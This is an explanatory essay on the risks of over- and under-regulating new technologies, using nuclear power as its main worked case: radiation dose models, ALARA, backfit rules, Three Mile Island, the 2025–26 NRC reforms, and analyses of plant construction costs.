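# Over-regulation and under-regulation of new technologies: the lessons of nuclear power and social media

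## The two errors and the problem of timing

Governments regulate technologies to prevent harm, for example by licensing reactors, reviewing drugs, limiting vehicle exhaust and making companies pay for injuries. Every such rule also delays or prevents things that people would have found useful, so governments can make two errors. Over-regulation, also known as regulatory overreach, means rules that prevent more benefit than harm. Under-regulation means absent or weak rules where stricter ones would have prevented more harm than benefit. Nuclear power is the standard example of over-regulation and social media of under-regulation, and people arguing about artificial intelligence cite both.

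In the simplest case a technology is either dangerous or not, and a government either restricts it or leaves it alone:

| | The technology is dangerous | The technology is safe, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Government restricts it | Correct: the rule prevents harm | False alarm: people lose the benefits for little or no gain in safety |
| Government leaves it alone | Missed warning: people suffer harm that a timely rule would have prevented | Correct: people get the benefits |

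Real technologies are neither wholly safe nor wholly dangerous. A drug can cure most patients and kill a few. A government can also over-regulate a dangerous technology by requiring more precautions than the danger justifies.

Statisticians call these type I and type II errors, but which error gets which label depends on the starting assumption. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* counts the approval of a bad product as type I. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses type I for the opposite mistake, such as a virus scanner flagging a harmless program. The terms "false alarm" and "missed warning" avoid this ambiguity.

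### Who notices which error

People harmed because a warning was missed can usually be identified, unlike those who would have gained from a product that nobody built. Drug approval is the best-studied case. In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, an essay by critics of the agency, points out that patients injured by an approved drug are traceable and might appear on television. Their injuries also expose the mistake, so it tends to get corrected. Most patients who die because the agency held back a drug never learn that it would have helped them, and nobody campaigns on their behalf.

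Officials respond to the complaints they hear. Econlib quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, as saying that congressional hearings criticizing the agency's approvals had been "so frequent that we aren't able to count them." Edgar and Rothman, in *New Rules for New Drugs*, conclude that the agency had every incentive to avoid approving bad drugs, even if that meant making larger errors by failing to approve good ones. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, adds a psychological reason: people dislike a loss far more than they like an equal gain, and a benefit that never arrived does not feel like a loss.

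People can see the forgone benefits once they have a comparison. In 1980 the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported in *FDA Drug Approval* that approval took 20 months on average and that other countries had approved some important drugs faster. Congress had already held hearings on this "drug lag".

The bias can also favor weak rules. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of products already on sale tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to particular people, while the harms are diffuse and delayed. The article cites an estimate that pollution from US coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010 through respiratory illness, but no death certificate names a power plant. These victims of weak rules are as anonymous as the patients waiting for an unapproved drug, so the bias depends on whether anyone can trace the harm to its cause.

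### When to act and how much to demand

A regulator must decide both when to act and how strict to be. Suppose a town opens a new road past a school. The council can post a speed limit on opening day or wait to see how people drive, and in either case the limit can be mild or strict. A 30-mile-an-hour sign on the first morning is early and mild, while a 10-mile-an-hour limit with speed bumps and cameras, adopted the week after a child's death, is late and strict. People arguing over "more" or "less" regulation often treat timing and strictness as one choice, although a person who wants rules early need not want them strict.

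The choices affect each other. A council that waits to set a speed limit learns which limit the road needs, but by then commuters have bought houses because the drive to work is fast, and they will oppose the limit.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this bind, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. Later the harm is plain, but change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Today these effects are well known but hard to do much about quickly.

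The power half of the problem comes from entrenchment, the process by which users, investments and institutions come to depend on a technology, which makes it harder to change. Technologies also come to depend on one another, so changing one requires changing many others. Companies and workers whose income depends on the product will also defend it.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting could solve the problem, so he proposed making decisions that are easy to correct. If such a decision is a mistake, people find out quickly and cheaply, and it does little damage before they undo it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that in practice this meant keeping several technical options alive, preferring choices with low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, and favoring many small units over a few huge ones. Collingridge distrusted projects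 with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure, including nuclear power, system-built high-rises and the US space shuttle. The same test applies to regulation, since a rule that nobody can repeal is also hard to correct.

Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that someone has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew that air pollution would be the problem. Collingridge's advice therefore requires some of the foresight he said was unavailable. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS cure, it may also be reasonable to move fast and accept less flexibility.

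Croy thinks that with most technologies we are somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and the record since 1980 mostly supports this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that new technologies often do harm through old mechanisms, such as combustion gases or toxic waste, which regulators already understand. Regulators did clean up cars, though only after letting millions of dirty ones onto the road. By the article's own account, this counts as success only where the damage is reversible. The hard cases are technologies whose risks depend on how people and societies respond to them, or whose capabilities are broad and poorly defined.

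### The pacing problem

Law also changes more slowly than technology, a difficulty scholars call the pacing problem. The writer Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, gives three causes in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018). Inventors can combine ever-cheaper digital parts in new ways, the public adopts new tools quickly and expects better ones, and government has become less able to adapt.

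Thierer treats the Collingridge dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two are better kept apart, because a legislature could solve one and still have the other. The dilemma is about not knowing what to put in a statute, and the pacing problem is about how long it takes to pass one.

The lag is more serious for technologies that need more new law. Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, argues that old statutes often cover new products. US courts, for instance, can apply the Copyright Act of 1976 to the training of AI models on copyrighted text. Kreps considers nuclear weapons a rare exception, so novel that Congress had to write a new statute in 1946. Another response to the lag is "soft law," meaning standards and codes of conduct that no government enforces. These are quick to revise, but companies can ignore them. Marchant,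 in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, defends soft law for AI only as the least bad option.

### Two default rules

When the evidence is incomplete, a regulator still has to treat the technology one way or the other. Two opposed defaults dominate the debate.

The precautionary principle is the idea that uncertainty about a danger does not excuse inaction. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The declaration says that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form, which a group of scientists, officials and activists urged in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce the technology. Intermediate versions, such as requiring a safety margin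 or the best available control equipment, fall between merely being willing to regulate under uncertainty and banning a technology until someone shows that it poses no appreciable risk.

The best argument for precaution is historical. Governments often ignored early warnings because nobody had yet proved the causal link, and with asbestos the proof came too late for many people who had breathed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the strong form also gives companies a reason to study their products, since they must show that the products are safe. Companies may prefer not to look if their products count as safe until someone proves otherwise.

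Another argument for precaution is that it works like insurance. Sunstein gives the example that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, even though the average loss from the gamble is slightly smaller ($19.80). He accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle as good sense but rejects the strong form, because restriction creates risks too. A slow drug regulator protects some patients but deprives others of treatment, and a ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Taken literally, the strong form forbids both a technology and the ban on it. In practice, governments apply it selectively. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

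Attempts to turn precaution into a formal decision rule run into similar trouble. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and officials can add iron acetate or do nothing. Scientists disagree on whether the chemical would save the lake, whether the lake will recover anyway, or whether it will die regardless. Score the lake's death at −12 and the chemical's harm to animals at −5:

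| | Chemical saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Here that is doing nothing, whose worst case is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Here that is adding the chemical, which falls short by at most 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Scholars have defended each rule as the proper meaning of precaution. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use maximin only for realistic threats whose probabilities can't be known, when the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes and the gains given up matter little. This is defensible, but the last condition will often fail for a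 technology with large benefits.

The opposite default is permissionless innovation, a phrase Thierer helped popularize. It means that people may launch new products without asking first, and governments deal with problems as they appear. The best argument for it starts from the information half of Collingridge's dilemma. If nobody can foresee a technology's effects, nobody can foresee its benefits either, so an official who must approve it in advance will be guessing. People learn what the effects are by using the technology. Thierer adds that advocates of early control rarely say exactly what they would require, and that societies have usually adapted to new technologies. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that supporters also credit the US policies that shielded the internet from regulation in the 1990s with creating modern online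 commerce.

The case for permissionless innovation is weak when mistakes become entrenched, because learning from mistakes works only if people can still correct them. The case is strong for a photo filter but poor for a chemical that stays in groundwater for a century.

### Permission first or payment afterward

Each default has a matching legal tool. Advance approval requires a company to get permission before anyone uses its product, as with drugs. After-the-fact liability lets the company sell at once but makes it pay for harm that a court traces to the product. Liability causes no delay, and it gives the company, which knows the product best, a reason to be careful. Liability works badly when illness appears decades later, when a court cannot establish the cause, or when the company could never pay for the damage. Approval can stop such harms before they happen, but it causes delay.

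Delay can do a lot of harm. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) studied a US law under which drug companies pay fees that fund faster reviews. It estimated that quicker access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Critics reply that the calculation understates the harm from withdrawn drugs, especially the painkiller Vioxx, so the size of the net gain is disputed.

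Requiring approval before launch is not necessarily stricter than imposing liability afterward, because an approval office can approve nearly every application and courts can award damages that bankrupt an industry. A nuclear plant needs a license before it can run, whereas social media companies needed no permission to launch and, under Section 230, a 1996 US law, are generally not liable for what their users post.

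### The two cases as people usually tell them

Critics of nuclear regulation say that the technology was safe enough by the 1970s, but regulators kept tightening the rules to address ever smaller risks. In their account, costs rose until utilities stopped ordering plants, and countries instead burned coal, which killed far more people than reactors would have. This was over-regulation only if the rules caused much of the rise in costs and the safety they added was worth less than the benefits they prevented.

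Social media is used as the opposite lesson. In this account, lawmakers left the platforms alone while researchers and insiders warned of damage to young people and democracy, and by the time the public was alarmed, billions of people and a vast advertising business depended on the platforms. Carvão and colleagues note that advocates of precaution blame today's mental health crisis and democratic backsliding on two decades of liability protection and missing rules. That claim holds only if the harms are real, the platforms caused them, the warnings were good enough to act on at the time, and some available rule would have prevented more harm than it caused.

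## How nuclear safety rules kept tightening

In the United States, a company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a nuclear power plant. The NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), tightened the requirements for those licenses for decades. They assumed that any dose of radiation carried some risk, so no plant's radioactive emissions were ever clearly low enough. They also added design requirements after lawsuits and accidents, and often applied them to plants already under construction.

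### The linear no-threshold model

A very large dose of radiation kills enough cells to cause burns or radiation sickness. This happens only above a known threshold, so a regulator can set a limit safely below it. A smaller dose can cause cancer years later by damaging DNA, and increasing the dose makes the cancer more likely but not more severe.

Scientists measure dose in sieverts, and American regulators in rem (1 sievert is 100 rem). Natural sources such as radon give the average American about 3 millisieverts a year. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, down to the smallest dose. With a common estimate of the slope:

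extra risk of fatal cancer = 5% × dose in sieverts

One millisievert therefore adds a risk of 1 in 20,000.

The slope of the LNT line comes largely from data on survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. Their cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 millisieverts. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which the NRC quotes on this point in its July 2026 proposal to rewrite its radiation rules, says that below that dose, ordinary variation in cancer rates increasingly hides any effect. Suppose 10,000 people each receive 1 millisievert. LNT predicts half an extra death. About 2,000 of these people will die of solid cancers anyway, and chance could easily move that number by 40 in either direction, so no study of this group could detect the extra half a death or rule it out.

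Researchers have tried to overcome this problem by following very large groups of nuclear workers for decades. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* describes two such projects, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study. Both are still running, but their results so far support a linear link between some cancers and cumulative radiation dose, even at low doses.

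The case against LNT is mainly biological. Cells repair damaged DNA, and they may cope better when the damage arrives slowly. A nuclear worker accumulates over a career the dose a bomb survivor received in moments. Radiation scientists allow for this by using a gentler slope at low doses, but they still assume no threshold. NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold would require either perfect repair or a single track of radiation that could do no harm, and that neither was likely. Some critics of LNT also claim that low doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis. In 2015, critics filed three petitions asking the NRC to drop LNT, largely on this ground. The agency refused in 2021, noting that none of the authoritative scientific advisory bodies supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

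On balance, the evidence better supports a risk that rises in proportion to radiation dose than a threshold high enough to matter for workers. A 2020 analysis cited by the NRC concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem, while US law allows workers to receive 5 rem a year. Nobody knows whether the far smaller doses received by a plant's neighbors carry a tiny risk or none. The NRC acknowledged this uncertainty in 1991, when it kept the linear no-threshold model as a matter of policy because it lacked convincing evidence of a threshold.

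### From LNT to ALARA

If every dose carries some risk, a plant that meets the legal limit can still prevent some expected deaths by reducing doses further. In 1959 the ICRP recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable." The wording later became "as low as reasonably achievable," or ALARA. Under this principle, plants have a duty to keep cutting doses even below the legal limit.

One way to decide what is reasonable is to put a price on dose. If the same 10,000 people each receive one millisievert, or 0.1 rem, their combined dose is 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000 person-rem. The American Institute of Physics reports that the NRC offers $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost, a figure from a 2022 agency report. Avoiding the whole dose would then justify spending 1,000 × $5,200 = $5.2 million, or about $10 million per expected death avoided.

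ALARA has a stopping point if each person-rem avoided is assigned a fixed dollar value. A shield that halves a group's dose from 1,000 to 500 person-rem is worth up to $2.6 million. A second shield that halves the remaining dose is worth up to $1.3 million, and a third up to $650,000. If each shield costs $1 million, the plant should buy two.

The rules rarely put a price on reducing radiation doses. An exception was the 1975 rule on the gases and liquids that reactors release, which adopted a figure of $1,000 per person-rem. But the general duty was to make every reasonable effort, and plant managers had no numerical standard for how much would satisfy an inspector. Extra shielding added to a plant's costs, but a plant that spent too little on it could face an enforcement action. The NRC wrote in 2026 that companies' own spending benchmarks varied widely and were generally significantly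 higher than its figure. It said the requirement to make reasonable efforts had gradually become an expectation that plants would use any available means to reduce doses.

What counts as "reasonable" can also change over time. If inspectors compare each plant with the best ones, every improvement raises the standard for the rest. The standard can rise too if they judge plants by what the industry can afford, because a cheaper reactor leaves more money for shielding.

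Adding up doses across a population can make trivial exposures look serious. If ten million people each receive a thousandth of a millisievert, about three hours' worth of natural radiation, the total is 1,000 person-rem, or half a predicted death. That figure is correct if the linear no-threshold (LNT) model holds at such low doses, but evidence at those doses is lacking.

The direct cost of ALARA appears modest, however. The NRC estimates in a draft analysis that its whole package of radiation changes would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, or roughly $100,000 per reactor if power plants got all of it. The estimate omits effects that the agency could not quantify, and it may miss much of the benefit to companies designing new reactors. Still, it suggests that ALARA alone did not make nuclear power unaffordable. Requirements about accidents and the environment changed plants the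 most.

### Calvert Cliffs

The standard for accidents was open-ended too. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but leaves the regulator to decide what is adequate.

The first sudden increase in requirements came from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did as little as it could to comply. Its hearing boards could ignore environmental questions that no party raised, and it accepted other agencies' conclusions on matters such as water quality. It also postponed the new reviews for plants that already had construction permits.

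Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC's approach to the National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery of the Act." The commission itself now had to weigh each plant's environmental harm, including the effects of its warm-water discharge, against its benefits. This applied even to plants already under construction, which the AEC had to review while it could still order changes. The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal.

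Licensing slowed while the staff wrote environmental statements for dozens of plants. Some utilities had to add cooling towers, and opponents gained new grounds for challenging a license. The ruling corrected an omission, since the Atomic Energy Commission had been approving very large plants while studying little besides their radioactivity. Complying was expensive partly because the commission had waited until so many plants were underway.

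Engineers were also learning more about accidents. Experiments in Idaho around 1970 raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheated reactor core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held hearings on the question for more than a year, then tightened its standards. Reactors had quickly grown larger, and regulators were writing many of the rules for large plants while the plants were under construction.

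### Backfits

A backfit is a new safety requirement that a regulator imposes on a plant that a company has already designed, licensed or built. The licensing system made backfits likely because a utility got a construction permit on the basis of a preliminary design, then applied for an operating license years later, when the plant was nearly complete. In between, the regulator could learn something new and ask for changes. Moving a pipe can cost far more in a half-finished building than on a drawing, because workers may have to tear out the supports, cables and ducts around it.

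The fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shows why regulators wanted backfits. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, including ones that served safety equipment and its backups. A single fire could therefore disable both, and in plants that were already running only a backfit could fix that. Rules that the NRC issued in 1980 required older plants to separate such cables, for example with a barrier able to withstand three hours of fire.

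### Three Mile Island

Safety rules next tightened sharply after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a control-room light suggested that it had closed. Operators thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

The containment building held in most of the radioactive material. Roughly two million people nearby received an average of about 0.01 millisievert, or 2,000 person-rem in total. LNT predicts one eventual death from that exposure. But the accident showed that regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe and had paid much less attention to small leaks made worse by confused operators. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew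 at Three Mile Island, even in an industry that people often cite as over-regulated.

The NRC stopped granting operating licenses for about a year. In 1980 it issued an action plan with well over a hundred items, which applied to both running and unfinished plants. Utilities had to retrain operators, add a technical adviser to each shift, review the layout of control rooms and install instruments that would show when the core was short of water. They also had to prepare emergency plans for everyone within about 10 miles. Those plans depended on local officials. At the Shoreham plant on Long Island, the county and state refused to take part, and the plant never entered commercial service.

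Some of these changes addressed exactly what had gone wrong, while others were only loosely related to it. The NRC imposed all these changes at once on an industry with dozens of unfinished reactors. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate the accident warned that regulations could become so voluminous and complex that they harmed safety. It blamed the accident mainly on people and organizations, and thought regulators had trusted equipment too much.

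### What the regulator answers for

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics argued that one agency could not do both honestly, and Congress agreed. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC, gave licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and gave research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

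The split removed a conflict of interest, but it also left nobody at the regulator responsible for counting the benefits lost when companies didn't build plants. Like the drug regulators described earlier, the NRC gets the blame for accidents but not for the smoke when a utility burns coal because licensing a reactor looks too slow.

President Trump made this argument in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), signed in May 2025. According to the order, the NRC tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the costs. The order also suggests that the agency has a financial motive for slow reviews, since it charges applicants by the hour. This claim is weaker, because the fees reimburse a budget that Congress sets and the agency doesn't profit from slow reviews.

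The NRC did not tighten every rule. Its 1991 rules kept the radiation limit for workers at 5 rem a year, although the ICRP had recommended cutting it to an average of 2. In 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to start work on a lower limit. In 2014 the agency asked for comments on other changes to its radiation standards, and most respondents opposed them, largely because they doubted that the safety benefit justified the cost. The NRC dropped the project in 2016. Carter's commission had complained that the NRC kept some of the AEC's promotional attitudes. The blame that regulators face for accidents explains why the agency responded so strongly to Three Mile Island, but it does not explain these refusals.

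### The brakes

The AEC adopted a rule to limit backfits in 1970, but its staff seldom applied it. In 1981 the NRC set up a committee to review new requirements that would affect many plants, and in 1985 it adopted a stricter backfit rule. The NRC would have to show that a backfit would substantially increase safety and that the increase justified the cost.

Suppose a plant has 30 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a severe accident that would expose the public to 5 million person-rem. The expected dose is 5,000,000 × 0.00001 × 30 = 1,500 person-rem. A device that halves the chance of the accident avoids 750 person-rem, worth $3.9 million at $5,200 per person-rem. A full analysis would also count avoided cleanup costs and property damage. If these add only modestly to the benefit and the device costs $40 million, it fails the cost-benefit test.

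The NRC's cost test for changes to existing plants has large exceptions. The law forbids the agency to consider costs when deciding what adequate protection requires, and a court struck down the 1985 version of the test in 1987 because it left unclear whether the agency could do so. Under the 1988 replacement, the NRC can skip the test when it considers a change necessary for adequate protection, as it did for some requirements after the Fukushima accident of 2011, or when a plant fails to comply with existing rules. Companies have sometimes successfully challenged the agency's use of these exceptions. In 2016 the NRC withdrew a change it had ordered on compliance grounds at two Illinois plants after their owner appealed.

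The NRC also tried to define how safe a plant should be. In 1986 it set a goal that nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant, with a similar goal for cancer. These goals guided the agency's analyses, but meeting them did not entitle a company to build. In 1989 the NRC created a combined license, under which a company could settle most design questions before construction. This addressed the worst feature of the old system, which let construction begin with many of those questions still open, but it came too late for almost all the plants Americans had built.

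In 1990 the NRC made the most direct attempt to set a radiation dose too low to regulate. It announced a policy called "below regulatory concern," which would have let it exempt some practices that gave any individual very small doses, generally no more than 10 millirem (0.1 millisievert) a year. Many people took this as permission to put radioactive waste in ordinary landfills. Congress revoked the policy in 1992.

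The backfit rule was probably the most effective of these measures, because it made the NRC write down the costs of a new requirement before imposing it on an existing plant. But it did not require the NRC to justify the rules it already had, which contributed to rules staying in force after the reasons for them had weakened.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Congress had begun to push for looser regulation before Trump's order. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. Trump's order went much further, giving the NRC 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations and requiring a decision on any new reactor within 18 months of application. It also called for strict limits on when the agency may demand the most disruptive kind of backfit, a design change after construction has started.

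The order criticizes LNT and ALARA by name. Trump argued that the models "lack sound scientific basis" and lead to irrational results, such as protecting people against doses smaller than those they get from nature. The comparison with nature works better as an argument about priorities, because money spent on avoiding such small doses could usually do more good elsewhere. It does not show that the doses are harmless, since LNT assigns a risk to natural radiation too.

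The Department of Energy, which oversees its own laboratories and contractors, acted first. *DOE kills radiation safety standard* (Camacho, 2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright ended the department's use of ALARA on January 9. A week later, a spokesperson told ExchangeMonitor that the standards had not changed "as of now" (*DOE denies ditching ALARA*, 2026). But AIP describes a January memorandum from Wright that removed the principle from all the department's directives and regulations, and by July *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported that the department had already stopped using it. The spokesperson may have meant only that staff had not yet rewritten the underlying rules.

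In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) but keep the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that any dose adds some cancer risk. Trump had asked it to reconsider LNT and to consider fixed limits below which no further precautions would be necessary. The NRC found no alternative to LNT that was ready for use in regulation, and concluded that the science did not support a fixed limit for cancer.

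| | Existing rules | July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Worker dose limit | 5 rem a year | 5 rem a year, with more room to average over several years |
| Duty below the limit | Keep doses as low as reasonably achievable | A "graded approach": training above 0.1 rem a year, individual monitoring above 0.5 rem, and stronger measures closer to the limit |
| When a plant may stop | No general fixed point | When it can show that a further measure costs too much, for example more than $5,200 per person-rem |

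The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) concludes that the NRC "retains LNT as a scientific model" but fundamentally changes how it applies the model.

Supporters of the change say that companies need to know when they have done enough. The NRC considered only clarifying what "reasonably" means, but decided that this would not fix the problem for long after decades of contrary practice. According to McDermott, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that it was "just removing the ambiguity." He expected little change at large existing plants but thought that designers of small new reactors could move faster. The agency also argues that excessive caution about tiny doses may do more harm than the doses themselves, because it holds back nuclear energy and other useful applications.

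The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency reaffirmed the science behind LNT while discarding ALARA, the principle that follows from it. The objection is strongest for workers. A person who received 5 rem every year for 40 years would accumulate 2 sieverts and, at 5 percent per sievert, a 10 percent risk of fatal cancer. Almost no plant worker comes near that dose today, partly because of ALARA. The NRC says its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, but a worker at the limit would pass 100 millisieverts in about two years, and health effects are visible among atomic bomb survivors at that dose. The safety of the new system will therefore depend on how strong the measures for doses below the limit are, and the NRC leaves much of that to guidance.

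Some people who favor nuclear power want a narrower reform. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it*, point out that the legal and political setting has changed more than the science. McGuire, of the pro-nuclear Nuclear Innovation Alliance, says the group supports keeping LNT but has concerns about other parts of the proposal. The NRC could have kept ALARA and added a binding price per person-rem, which would supply most of what the principle lacked.

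As of early December 2026, the radiation rule is still a proposal. In March, NRC officials said they were on target to finish the rewrite by Trump's deadline of November 23, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed February 17, 2027, as the expected date for the final radiation rule. The agency has finished some other parts, including an October rule that lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It then set schedules meant to resolve most contested licensing hearings in about a year, down from several years in many earlier cases, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing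 Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

*US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, considers the NRC's independence compromised, partly because the agency must submit rule changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejects this and says the NRC will take longer than 18 months over a license if safety requires it. For most of the agency's history, an accident threatened it more than a delay did, but under Trump's order it is to lose fee income when it misses a deadline.

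## How much of nuclear power's decline regulation explains

By the early 1980s American utilities had ordered 246 gigawatts of nuclear capacity and canceled about 110 gigawatts of it. A large reactor provides slightly more than one gigawatt. Utilities had placed no orders since 1978. These figures come from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress. In the report's foreword, OTA called nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider."

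Regulation is to blame for nuclear power's decline only if it made plants much more expensive and that expense was the main reason utilities stopped building them. The evidence that regulation made plants much more expensive is fairly good, although nobody has measured the effect well. It is less clear that expense was the main reason, because utilities had other strong reasons to stop.

### How fast costs rose

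Analysts usually compare plants by overnight cost, which excludes interest paid during construction, as if the plant were built overnight. The best early evidence is *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), by the Energy Information Administration, a federal statistical agency. It covered 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars, the full cost, including interest, rose from about $700 per kilowatt of capacity for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. Three-quarters of the increase was in overnight cost, so the later plants took far more labor, materials and equipment.

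Utilities forecast an average overnight cost of $615 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1974–75, but the actual figure was $2,346. Their estimates were still too low when the plants were 90 percent complete.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, measured how the cost of 107 US plants changed with experience. In many industries, cost falls by a fairly steady percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Engineers call that percentage the learning rate:

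cost ∝ (cumulative capacity)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Planners have typically assumed a learning rate of 1 to 10 percent for nuclear power, meaning that the cost of a new plant falls by that much each time capacity doubles. The American rate was −115 percent, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. At that rate, three doublings, such as from 10 to 80 gigawatts, multiply the cost by about ten.

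An average like this could hide progress on particular designs, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard reactor designs that American companies had built in quantity. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

### Where the money went

For 1976 to 1987, the researchers had detailed accounts for one type of plant, built around the same Westinghouse reactor throughout. They found that 72 percent of the cost increase came from indirect costs, which pay for supporting the work (engineers, supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes), not for the concrete and pipes or the labor of installing them.

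New rules are an obvious reason to hire more engineers and supervisors. Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) describes how this worked at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. If one component got in the way of another, the crew could not move it until they had tagged the conflict, referred it to an engineer and received an approved drawing. They had to work somewhere else in the meantime. Each change took days or weeks, and there were thousands of them. The paper also cites an estimate that quality control accounts for 23 percent of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41 percent of the cost of its structural steel.

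But regulation does not explain all of the 72 percent. In 1988 the accounts' compilers listed the spread of safety rules and standards first among the causes, followed by construction that began too soon after the engineering, managers distracted by inspections and reviews, and low morale among workers. Some of these problems result from changing rules, but others would arise in any large project that started before its drawings were ready.

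### The 30 percent figure

To examine the causes more closely, Eash-Gates and colleagues modeled the cost of the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. Its design stayed the same from 1976 to 1987, but the amount of steel that workers installed per hour fell by 40 percent and the amount of concrete by 50 percent. Productivity in US construction as a whole fell by only about 14 percent over the same period.

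The researchers then attributed roughly 30 percent of the rise in the building's cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety oversight that interfered with work on site, such as inspections that delayed a crew. They attributed another 30 percent to research and development, including redesign, and the remaining 40 percent or so to other declines in performance, for example when workers lacked tools or became discouraged.

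The first figure describes one structure, which made up only 3 to 4 percent of the plant's direct cost. Writers often quote it as regulation's share of the rise in nuclear costs, and the Institute for Progress applies it to whole plants. Regulation's share might be smaller for a turbine hall, which matters less for safety, and larger for the cables that serve emergency equipment.

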